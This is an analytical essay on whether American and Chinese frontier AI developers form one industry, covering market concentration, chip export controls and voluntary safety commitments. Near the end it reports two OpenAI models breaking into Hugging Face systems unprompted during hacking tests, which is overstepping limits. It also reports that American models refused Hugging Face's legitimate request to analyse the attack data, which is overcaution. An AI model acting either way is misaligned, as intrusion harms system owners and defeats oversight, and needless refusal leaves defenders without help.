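# Frontier AI as one industry or two: concentration and self-regulation across the US–China divide

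## What self-regulation is and who builds frontier AI in the two countries

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the moment, each of which can do many kinds of work, from writing and programming to making images. Training such a model takes an enormous amount of computing power, so few companies do it, and nearly all of them are American or Chinese. The law still requires fairly little of them. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, found that most efforts to manage the risks were voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legally required. Managing the risks therefore depends a good deal on what the companies require of themselves and each other.

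### The basic terms

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. What counts as "near" is a judgement call, and China has anywhere from a handful of frontier developers to dozens, depending on the cutoff.

*Self-regulation* means rules that the companies in an industry set for themselves and apply to one another, with or without government encouragement. A company that follows a safety rule it wrote for itself is taking part in self-regulation only if its competitors have the same rule and someone objects when one of them breaks it.

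A *voluntary commitment* is something weaker, a public promise to do what no law requires. The best-known ones in this field are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, which the UK and South Korea announced in May 2024. As this example suggests, governments can be closely involved in voluntary promises, and in China they are even more involved. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, writes that developers in China must register every public-facing AI product with the country's internet regulator, supply documentation and pass a security assessment before release. Remler sees this system as an instrument of political control. That reading is contestable, but either way a Chinese company makes its voluntary promises in addition to meeting compulsory requirements.

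A *safety framework* is a document in which a developer says which severe risks it tests for, what level of risk is too high, and what it will do when a model reaches that level. For example, if tests show that a model could give real help to someone building a biological weapon, the company adds stronger protections before release or doesn't release the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put extra safeguards on new models because their own tests could not rule out that kind of misuse. By November 2025, at least 12 companies had a framework, more than twice as many as at the start of that year.

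The last term is *open weights*. A model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training produces and that determine its output. Some developers publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and change the model. Others keep their models closed, which means they hold the weights on their own servers and sell access through an app or an API (a connection that lets other software send requests to the model).

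This difference affects what a safety rule can achieve. A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, add safeguards later, or shut the model down. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this to the copies other people download. Developers have tried to make open models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge before release, but Bengio and colleagues cite research in which further training on fewer than 100 examples undid the effect. So a developer that publishes its weights is much less able to keep a promise about who may use its model, or for what.

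### Why a small number of firms might help

Economists usually expect self-regulation to hold better when an industry has few firms. Three companies form only three pairs of rivals, and each can monitor the other two, but fifteen form 105 pairs, and a firm that cuts corners can hope that nobody notices. If one of three companies causes a disaster, customers and legislators will probably blame the other two as well, so each has a stake in how the others behave. One firm among fifty gains little from protecting a reputation it shares with forty-nine others. Three chief executives can also agree on a rule more easily than fifty can. Having few firms doesn't guarantee good rules, however, and can make it easier to fix prices. The argument assumes that the few firms are the whole industry, since a company outside the group that sells much the same product can pick up whatever business the careful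 ones turn away.

### The developers

In the Fortune opinion piece *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) sorts the American developers into companies that began with AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) and technology giants that moved into them later (Google, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia). For China, the table below lists the seven developers that Remler treats as leading, plus ByteDance because of its size.

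| Developer | Kind of company | Open weights? |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | |
| OpenAI | AI company, maker of ChatGPT | Main models closed; an open family, gpt-oss, in August 2025 |
| Anthropic | AI company, maker of Claude | No |
| Google | Search and advertising giant, maker of Gemini | Main models closed; smaller Gemma models open |
| xAI | AI company founded by Elon Musk, maker of Grok | Some older models only |
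| Meta | Social media giant | Yes for its Llama models |
| Amazon | Online retailer and cloud provider | Mostly closed |
| Nvidia | Designer of AI chips | Yes for its Nemotron models |
| **China** | | |
| DeepSeek | Offshoot of a quantitative hedge fund | Yes |
| Moonshot AI | Start-up, maker of Kimi | Yes |
| Z.ai (also Zhipu or Knowledge Atlas) | Spin-off from Tsinghua University, maker of GLM | Yes |
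| Alibaba | E-commerce and cloud giant, maker of Qwen | Many models, not all |
| Tencent | Games and messaging giant | Yes |
| Baidu | Search company | Yes |
| MiniMax | Start-up | Yes |
| ByteDance | Owner of TikTok | Some models |

The last column needs some care because a company can release some models with open weights and keep others closed. Remler describes the seven Chinese developers' systems in general as open-weight. That is their usual practice, but there are exceptions. In the model data of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B has open weights, while its larger Qwen3-Max is available only through an API. American developers usually keep their weights closed. OpenAI's gpt-oss is open, but in the same data its GPT-5 is not, and neither are the main Claude, Gemini and Grok models of 2025.

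The number of Chinese companies that belong on the list is harder to settle. Gul thinks it is in the dozens, and adds Huawei, iFlytek, SenseTime, StepFun and Baichuan, among others. Some of the newcomers are surprising. Xiaomi, which makes over a hundred products, released its first MiMo models in 2025, and within a year they accounted for nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers choose among AI models. Meituan, a food-delivery company, trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips and released it in June 2026. By the end of that month, Meituan was in OpenRouter's top three.

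Those facts show striking demand, but low prices also attract traffic on a marketplace, so they don't show that Xiaomi or Meituan is close to the frontier in capability. Under the strict definition, the Chinese group is probably closer in size to Remler's seven than to Gul's dozens. The equivalent cut is more severe in America. Gul describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which would exclude four of the seven American names in the table. The choice of definition affects any measure of how concentrated the industry is.

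### How far behind the Chinese models are

The best models are American, and the best Chinese ones trail by about half a year. Estimates vary a good deal, partly because the gap has changed over time and partly because people measure different things.

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that index, every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models were seven months behind on average, never less than four and at one point fourteen. In the spring of 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier.

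Other 2026 estimates of the lag are shorter. Epoch AI (2026) found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. This gap approximates the one between China and America only because the strongest open models have mostly been Chinese. A Mozilla report compared the two countries directly and also found a four-month lag for Chinese open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

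Then in July Moonshot released Kimi K3, and for about a week the gap seemed to have closed. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building what users see on a web page) in tests by the evaluator Arena. In Arena's broader text ranking, Kimi placed above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and cost 40% less.

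Harder tests, however, put Kimi K3 well below the leading American models in hacking, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American government institutes. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. The testers also checked whether models could use 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, to run their own code on the target, the most serious outcome. The best American models succeeded on 20 of the flaws on average, and Kimi K3 on none. The evaluation was preliminary and covered only hacking, and the testers had switched off system-level safeguards on the American models to see their full ability, but these caveats probably don't account for a difference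 of 20 flaws to none. Kimi K3 is still not harmless, since it completed the whole network attack once in ten tries.

Hacking is also the area with the most careful estimates of how many months open-weight models trail the frontier. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026) judged that the best open-weight model it had tested, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, was 4 to 7 months behind, down from 6 to 10 for earlier open models. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks to estimate a lag of 6 to 7 months for the later GLM-5.3. The two estimates use different measures, so they don't show that the gap grew again.

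The most recent figures cover general ability. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23 and published its weights on November 4. According to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), the model scored about 46 to 47 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, 11 to 12 points below the leading closed models. The article also cites a much more favorable result from another index, on which Kimi took 93 days to reach the level of an unnamed American model.

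Some of the disagreement arises because some reports give the gap in percentages instead of months. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put the difference in performance at around 3% in October, the lowest on record. Caixin Global (2026), a privately owned business news outlet, had reported 2.7% from Stanford University's AI Index in April. These figures are compatible with a lag of many months. In Epoch AI's data for late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max 145.3, a difference of less than 6%, when Epoch estimated that Chinese models trailed by months.

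The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* why the gap is hard to measure in months. Companies release models in jumps, so there is rarely an American model with exactly the same score as the Chinese one, and the answer depends on whether one compares with the next model up, the next one down, or a smooth line through all of them. In Epoch's figures, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, both released on the same day in April 2025, scored 146.8 and 144.9. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 145.3 a hundred days later, which put China a little over three months behind o4-mini. But China had still not caught up with o3 in December, when DeepSeek-V3.2 came out with 144.6. The margins of error on all these scores overlap, so even the order of the models is uncertain, and so are estimates such as "four months" or "eight months".

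The gap may be about to widen, because two changes this autumn have made it harder for Chinese companies to develop models. OpenAI and Anthropic have got better at blocking distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, and on November 19 a US rule took effect that restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who say that Z.ai has missed its November date for GLM-5.5 and may not release it until 2027, though it has released a smaller model, GLM-5.4. Moonshot reportedly expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*,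 mentions a forecast lag of up to nine months, but forecasts of this gap have a poor record. Axios noted that before Kimi K3, American policymakers had been taking comfort in estimates of six to twelve months.

With a lag of half a year, the three American leaders might treat each other as the only rivals who count, but whatever they decline to build or sell could soon be available from Beijing or Hangzhou, often as a free download. This makes it hard to draw conclusions from the small number of firms without first asking whether they form one industry or two, and whether a rule adopted in one country can take hold in the other.

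## How concentrated the industry is, counted as one and as two

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, H. It is the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares, where each share is written as a fraction of one. A monopoly has H = 1, and ten equal firms have H = 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. Squaring makes large firms count for much more than small ones. If one firm has 91% of a market and nine others have 1% each, H is 0.83, fairly close to a monopoly.

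The index is easier to interpret as its inverse, 1/H, which is the number of equal firms that would produce the same H. This effective number of firms is ten for the ten equal firms and 1.2 for the giant with nine small rivals. Under the merger guidelines that American antitrust agencies issued in 2023, a market is highly concentrated if H is above 0.18, or fewer than about 5.6 effective firms. This threshold is a useful reference, though there is no particular reason to think that self-regulation starts to work at the same point.

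### Joining two blocs

Suppose bloc A has a share s of the combined market. A company with a share a of A's own market then has a share s·a of the whole, and the square of that is s²·a². Adding up the squares for every company in A gives s²·H(A). Bloc B has the remaining 1 − s, and the same steps give (1 − s)²·H(B). So for the two blocs together:

H = s²·H(A) + (1 − s)²·H(B)

In an invented example, three American firms have 50, 30 and 20 percent of their bloc's market, so H(A) = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, or 2.6 effective firms. Seven Chinese firms have equal shares of theirs, so H(B) = 0.14, or 7 effective firms. If the American bloc has 80% of the combined market, then H = 0.64 × 0.38 + 0.04 × 0.14, which is about 0.25, or 4 effective firms. The combined industry is less concentrated than the American bloc and more concentrated than the Chinese one.

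The answer depends mostly on s, the American share. With an American share of 95%, the same ten firms would amount to 2.9 effective firms. The maximum is 9.6, the sum of the effective numbers for each bloc taken separately, and reaching it would require an American share of only 27%. Different measures of the blocs' sizes give very different results.

### Revenue

The American companies are far ahead by revenue. *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, an article by 张 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, summarises Epoch AI's estimates for September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year and OpenAI about $40 billion. The six leading Chinese companies were together earning about $11 billion: ByteDance $4 billion, Alibaba $2.4 billion, Z.ai $1.8 billion, Moonshot and DeepSeek about $1 billion each, and MiniMax $0.8 billion.

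These figures give an H of 0.53 for the two American companies (1.9 effective firms) and 0.23 for the six Chinese companies (4.4 effective firms). The American share is 91%, so the combined industry has an H of 0.43, or 2.3 effective firms. Adding the six Chinese companies to the two American ones raises the effective number by less than half a firm.

The comparison leaves out Google, Meta and xAI, which matters more than any error in the Chinese figures. If Google earned as much from its models as OpenAI does (a guess, for illustration), the American number would rise to 2.8 and the combined number to 3.3. Estimates of DeepSeek's revenue differ by a factor of two. China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) reports a figure of $0.5 billion from the research firm Rhodium Group. Using that figure would lower the Chinese number only from 4.4 to 4.1.

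The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic also grew quickly, from $30 billion a year at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August (Epoch AI, 2026). Anthropic accounted for only $9 billion of the starting figure, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Its share of the pair's revenue therefore rose from under a third to over 60%, yet H for the two companies barely moved, from 0.58 to 0.53. H doesn't depend on which firm leads, but a change of leader could greatly affect whether the two can agree on a rule.

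A bigger problem is that revenue understates how much people use Chinese models. When a developer publishes its weights, other companies can run the model and keep the money. In August, Z.ai put GLM 5.3 Flash on the OpenRouter marketplace at half price and published the weights at the same time. According to 张, twelve competitors were offering the model within a day and 26 within three weeks, eight of them for less than Z.ai charged. Z.ai's share of the model's traffic fell from 88% to 22%, while total use grew. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models.

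### Usage

The Chinese share is much larger when measured by use, which is usually counted in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cites Bloomberg's figure that Chinese models handled about 60% of the tokens American companies used on OpenRouter in July. The share was less than 10% a year earlier, according to another estimate. If the American share were 40%, the hypothetical industry above would have 8.9 effective firms instead of 4.

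Shares of tokens are very different from shares of spending because Chinese models are much cheaper. TechNode (2026) reports a UBS estimate that Chinese developers often charge 10% to 20% of what foreign rivals charge for API access. On OpenRouter, Anthropic has about 12% of the tokens but receives roughly half of the spending, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenRouter is also a small part of the world market. According to OpenRouter, MiniMax's M3.1 Flash handled 1.47 trillion tokens there in one week in October. CnTechPost's *ByteDance daily token usage tops 100 trillion as AI race heats up* (2026) reports that ByteDance was already handling more than 100 trillion tokens a day in March. Low prices attract traffic on OpenRouter, so the 60% figure isn't a good measure of the Chinese share of American business in general.

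### Computing power

Computing power is the best guide to who can train the next generation of models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five American developers were using for research, training and serving customers at the end of 2025. OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta 1 million and xAI 0.62 million. These estimates give an H of 0.22, or 4.5 effective firms, more than twice as many as when measured by revenue.

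These estimates are uncertain, especially for Google and Meta, which own huge numbers of chips but use many of them to choose advertisements or, in Google's case, to serve cloud customers. As Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains, that work is hard to separate cleanly from frontier AI. DeepMind's figure could be from 1 to 2.5 million. Across that range, with the other four held fixed, the effective number stays between 4.1 and 4.5, so the uncertainty in DeepMind's figure affects H only slightly.

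Only national totals are available for China, and they disagree. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or roughly 1 million H100-equivalents. That figure excludes smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two higher estimates, 2.7 million from counting chips, including smuggled ones and those rented through foreign clouds, and 2.8 million from adding up the work that Chinese AI systems do. The second estimate depends heavily on how much of the time China's chips are in use, and could be anywhere from 1.9 to 5.6 million.

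The estimates for the joined industry assume that Chinese frontier developers use all of this computing power and divide it in proportion to their revenue. The first assumption is certainly too generous, since the national totals include chips for surveillance and video recommendations. Under these assumptions, the joined industry has 5.9 effective firms with Epoch AI's Chinese total and 7.9 with ChinaTalk's. Measured by computing power, its H is between 0.13 and 0.17, below the antitrust agencies' 0.18 line for a highly concentrated industry, while the five American firms alone are above that line.

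| Measure | American share | Effective firms, US | Effective firms, China | Effective firms, joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, September 2026 | 91% | 1.9 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Computing power, end of 2025 | 69–86% | 4.5 | 4.4 (assumed) | 5.9–7.9 |
| Tokens used by US companies on OpenRouter, July 2026 | about 40% | unknown | unknown | unknown |

Investment suggests that the American share of computing power will stay high. In Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, Tian and Wright expect Chinese companies to spend $139 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, about double what they spent in 2025, compared with about $800 billion of data-centre investment in America.

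Chip ownership is concentrated in a different set of companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use, and Anthropic now rents a whole data centre from xAI, a competitor. A rule applied through the chips' owners would need the cooperation of Microsoft and Oracle, which are not among the five developers listed.

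The best measure of concentration depends on the rule. A promise not to train a certain kind of model mainly binds companies with the chips to train it, so computing power matters most. For a rule about screening customers, usage is more relevant, because more people have the chance to misuse a popular model. Revenue is a reasonable guide to which companies could pay for careful testing.

### Whether the Chinese bloc is concentrated

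Remler counts at least seven capable Chinese developers, which challenges the idea that both blocs have few firms. If the seven had equal shares, H would be 0.14, below the threshold for high concentration. But it isn't obvious which seven to count. Remler leaves out ByteDance, the Chinese company with the highest AI revenue. Rhodium Group also lists seven, but with ByteDance and the video company Kuaishou in place of Tencent and Baidu, according to 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). Five companies are on both lists (Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai), and nine are on at least one.

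The six companies' revenues are far from equal, so they count as only 4.4 effective firms. Hosting models for other companies is even more concentrated. Yicai Global (2025) cites figures from the research firm IDC showing that ByteDance had 49% of the market in the first half of 2025, Alibaba 27% and Baidu 17%, measured by tokens on Chinese public clouds. These shares give an H of about 0.34, or 2.9 effective firms.

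IDC's measure is fairly narrow. It mainly covers business customers on public clouds, according to KrASIA's *How ByteDance’s Volcano Engine holds nearly half of China’s MaaS market*. The same article reports that ByteDance's share of revenue is a few points lower than its share of tokens because it charges less than average. The whole market was worth only 3.07 billion yuan (about $450 million) in 2025, according to IDC analyst Li. Many government and business clients instead install models on their own machines, a market that CnTechPost's *IDC expects China's token consumption to surge 20-fold in 2026* (2026) describes as far more fragmented.

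China has a few large distributors and more companies that make models. That could help self-regulation in one respect. If ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu all refused to host a model that failed some safety test, their refusal would cover 93% of the business IDC measured, whoever had trained the model. It wouldn't cover people who downloaded the weights and ran the model themselves.

The big Chinese companies have so far shown little restraint towards one another, at least on price. In May 2024 ByteDance cut the price of one of its main models by 99.3%, to 0.0008 yuan per thousand tokens, and Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu quickly followed, according to KrASIA's *Who leads China's AI cloud race?* API prices in China fell by 92% that year, according to China Innovation Watch's *Zhipu and MiniMax burn $10 for every $1 in revenue* (2026), which attributes the fall to DeepSeek. At the Lunar New Year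 in 2026 the same four companies competed for users instead, by building their chatbots into holiday cash giveaways and the state broadcaster's gala. Remler reports that Tencent's chatbot passed 50 million daily users over the holiday.

Companies in a price war may still agree about safety, as airlines do when they compete on fares but share safety data. But a price war leaves less money for anything customers won't pay for. Rhodium Group estimates that gross margins (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service) were about 65% at Anthropic and 45% at DeepSeek in 2026, but only 26% at Z.ai and 18% at MiniMax. Li thinks price is becoming less dominant, with hosting companies now also competing on performance and tools. Chinese developers have also raised some prices recently. If that continues, a costly safety rule would become easier to afford.

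Investors have prevented much of the consolidation that losses like these would normally cause. Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised about 9 billion yuan in 2025 and 179 billion in the first eight months of 2026, partly through stock-market listings, and state funds and related institutions supplied about a quarter of the direct investment in Chinese AI that year. Newcomers such as Meituan and Xiaomi have kept arriving. Some companies have retreated, but only partially. Huawei Cloud planned to start withdrawing two of its openPangu services on November 30, according to a notice alongside EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* (2026). Z.ai has largely stopped installing models on clients' own machines, a business that fell from 74% of its revenue in 2025 to 14% in the first half of 2026.

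A fall in share prices could change this quickly. Tian and Wright think that further expansion probably depends on the stock market, so mergers or closures may follow once the money runs out. These would make the Chinese bloc more concentrated, but perhaps not more stable. The investor Tunguz describes how the lead in usage among open models passed from DeepSeek to MiniMax and Moonshot, then shifted again as Xiaomi, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek released new ones. Companies find it hard to agree on a common rule when each has reason to hope that its next model will take the lead.

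### Where to draw the line at the frontier

The strict cut-off places only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at the frontier and treats the Chinese companies as followers. H by computing power is then 0.34, or 2.9 effective firms. The American share is 100%, so H is the same whether one counts one industry or two.

A loose cut-off has little effect on H. If thirty equal Chinese companies, rather than six unequal ones, shared the million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's estimate, the combined industry would have 6.1 effective firms instead of 5.9.

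I don't think this means the other twenty-four companies would be harmless.

H gives small companies very little weight because it squares their shares, but a small company can break a rule as easily as a large one. Counting all eight American companies instead of two raises the effective number, measured by revenue, only from 1.9 to 2.3, but it raises the number of pairs that have to watch each other from 1 to 28. A simple headcount is therefore probably the better guide to how hard a rule would be to negotiate and monitor.

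The best-known developers outside both blocs are Mistral AI in France, Naver and LG in South Korea, and the Technology Innovation Institute and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. None of them meets the strict definition, and they are not prominent among open models either. According to BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, four of the five best open-weight models in August 2026 were Chinese, so at most one came from these developers.

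These countries have growing access to chips. Epoch AI reports that around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025 went to what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", meaning computing projects that governments outside the US support in their national interest. These projects depend on the American chip supply, and buying chips falls far short of training a frontier model. Even if a single company from a third country won 5% of the whole market, the number of effective firms in the invented industry would rise only from 4 to 4.4.

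## What joins the American and Chinese industries and what separates them

An American and a Chinese developer may buy chips from different suppliers and still compete for the same customer in Jakarta. The question of whether the two countries' developers form one industry may therefore have no single answer, and it helps to look separately at what they buy, whom they sell to, what they learn from each other, and who is harmed when a model does damage.

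### Inputs

The most important input is chips, and the US government has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2026 it relaxed the rules somewhat. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had been refusing almost all applications to sell Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not Nvidia's best, and it now began to consider them case by case. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), sellers had to show that the exports wouldn't leave American customers short of chips, that the buyers screened their own users, and that an independent American laboratory had tested the products.

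Companies applied to sell 3.4 million chips and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent could each buy 75,000 from Nvidia, and subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent could each buy the same number from AMD. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100. If all the approved chips had arrived, they would have nearly doubled the roughly one million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025.

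In July a senior BIS official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. In August it let the first H200s through to ByteDance and Tencent under its own import licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, adds that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, and that Chinese-made chips already led the mainland market.

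By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's reported sales. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter to October 25. For 600,000 chips, that would be $4,000 each, but an H200 costs tens of thousands of dollars. Either the stockpile is smaller than the sources think or most of it reached Hong Kong through sales that Nvidia counts elsewhere. Nvidia has now stopped these shipments without explaining why.

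Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries, and the US rule of November 19 is meant to stop that. A company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a US government measure on which an H200 scores about 15,800. About 760 H200s reach that threshold, less than a thousandth of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above this level have until February 17, 2027 to get a licence.

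The research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of cloud companies' deals already delayed or cancelled because of the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). It also found that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China despite the controls. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts once cooling and networking are included, so this is very roughly a million H100s, or a smaller number of newer chips. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may now train their models at home and use data centres abroad mainly to run them.

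The US government also restricts particular organisations through the Entity List. American companies need a licence to send controlled technology to anyone on the list and usually can't get one. BIS added Zhipu, now called Z.ai, in January 2025, alleging that its research helped modernise China's military. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis. In March 2025 BIS added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit institute that publishes open models, and the academy also objected. The list restricts what Americans may send to these organisations, but it doesn't stop an American company from downloading a model that Z.ai has published.

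Frontier AI is increasingly two industries as far as inputs are concerned. The separation is incomplete because Chinese companies still use many American chips, bought legally or otherwise, and chips last for years. But both governments are trying to complete it. The separation makes it harder to enforce a common rule through chip suppliers, which could refuse to serve developers that break it. Nvidia loses influence over a Chinese company each time that company replaces Nvidia chips with Huawei's.

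### Customers

Inside China the two blocs hardly compete. The registration system that Remler describes applies to AI services for the public, and none of the leading American developers offers its chatbot there. The rules exempt tools that a company uses only internally, but the American developers have themselves stopped serving most of that market. OpenAI began blocking requests from China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic went further and stopped serving any company, wherever it operates, that is more than half owned by companies from China or other countries Anthropic doesn't serve. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that this would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

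The ban didn't end Chinese use of Anthropic's models, and its coding tool, Claude Code, remained popular with Chinese programmers, according to AsiaOne's *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (2026). Then users found that a version of the tool contained code for identifying people in China. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic said the company had begun this as an experiment in March 2026 to counter unauthorised resellers and distillation, and had already planned to remove the code. Anthropic had already barred Alibaba's employees from using Claude Code, and Alibaba now banned it too. *Alibaba Prohibits Employees from Using Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, reports that Alibaba classed the tool as high-risk software, banned it at work from July 10 and told staff to use its own tool, Qoder. Alibaba also told them to remove Claude models from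 company computers, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Alibaba reportedly bans Claude Code for employees, citing security concerns*.

Outside China things are very different, mainly because of open weights. Chinese models account for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models, according to *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026). Downloads are a crude measure of use, since automated systems may fetch the same small model thousands of times, while a company may download a model once and use it for years. But some well-known American companies do use Chinese models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that its customer-service system relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

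Competition authorities can test whether American and Chinese models belong to one market by imagining that a single company owned all the American models and raised their prices by 5%. If so many customers left for Chinese models that the increase lost money, the American models aren't a separate market. The company breaks even when it loses a fraction t/(t + m) of its sales, where t is the price rise and m is the gross margin, both as fractions of the original price. With t = 0.05 and Anthropic's margin of about 0.65, that fraction is 0.05/0.70, or about 7%. Losing more than about 7% of sales to Chinese models would therefore be enough to make the two blocs one market.

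Nobody has directly tested whether customers treat American and Chinese models as substitutes, and the evidence is mixed. The rapid growth of Chinese models on OpenRouter shows that many customers there can switch. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue has also soared, even though Chinese models cost far less, so many customers evidently don't see them as substitutes. Probably American and Chinese models share a market for routine work, such as sorting documents, and the hardest programming jobs still go mostly to American models.

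American and Chinese companies can compete for the same buyers in third countries. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, had built language models for Southeast Asia on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. In November 2025 it released a version built on Qwen. The US government can influence this competition through chip exports. Its November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts qualifying companies with American headquarters. That should make it easier for an American cloud company than for a Malaysian one to open a data centre in Malaysia, but it does little to stop a Malaysian company from running a Chinese model on computers it already has.

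A safety rule can drive customers away just as a price rise can, and something like this happened at Hugging Face in July 2026. Two OpenAI models had broken into the company's systems without being told to while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026), also from ChinaTechNews.com, reports that OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", said no customer data was compromised, paused some of its testing and added safeguards. When Hugging Face wanted an AI model to analyse the attack data, the leading American models declined because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI model used to stop rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 instead.

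Some coverage makes this sound like a duel. *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026) and *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026) both ran under headlines in which the Chinese model contained or stopped the attack. Reuters described a more modest job, analysing the intrusion, though that is certainly part of ending it.

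Even so, it is a clear example of substitution. A customer had a legitimate need, American rules got in the way, and the customer used a Chinese model instead. GLM-5.2 was sufficient even though it was months behind the frontier in hacking. Z.ai didn't have to earn anything from this use, so competition of this kind may not appear in revenue figures at all.

The American models refused because they couldn't identify the customer. A developer that had checked in advance who the defenders were could have kept this customer, so the incident doesn't show that every safety rule loses customers to China. We also can't infer from one incident how many other customers have switched.

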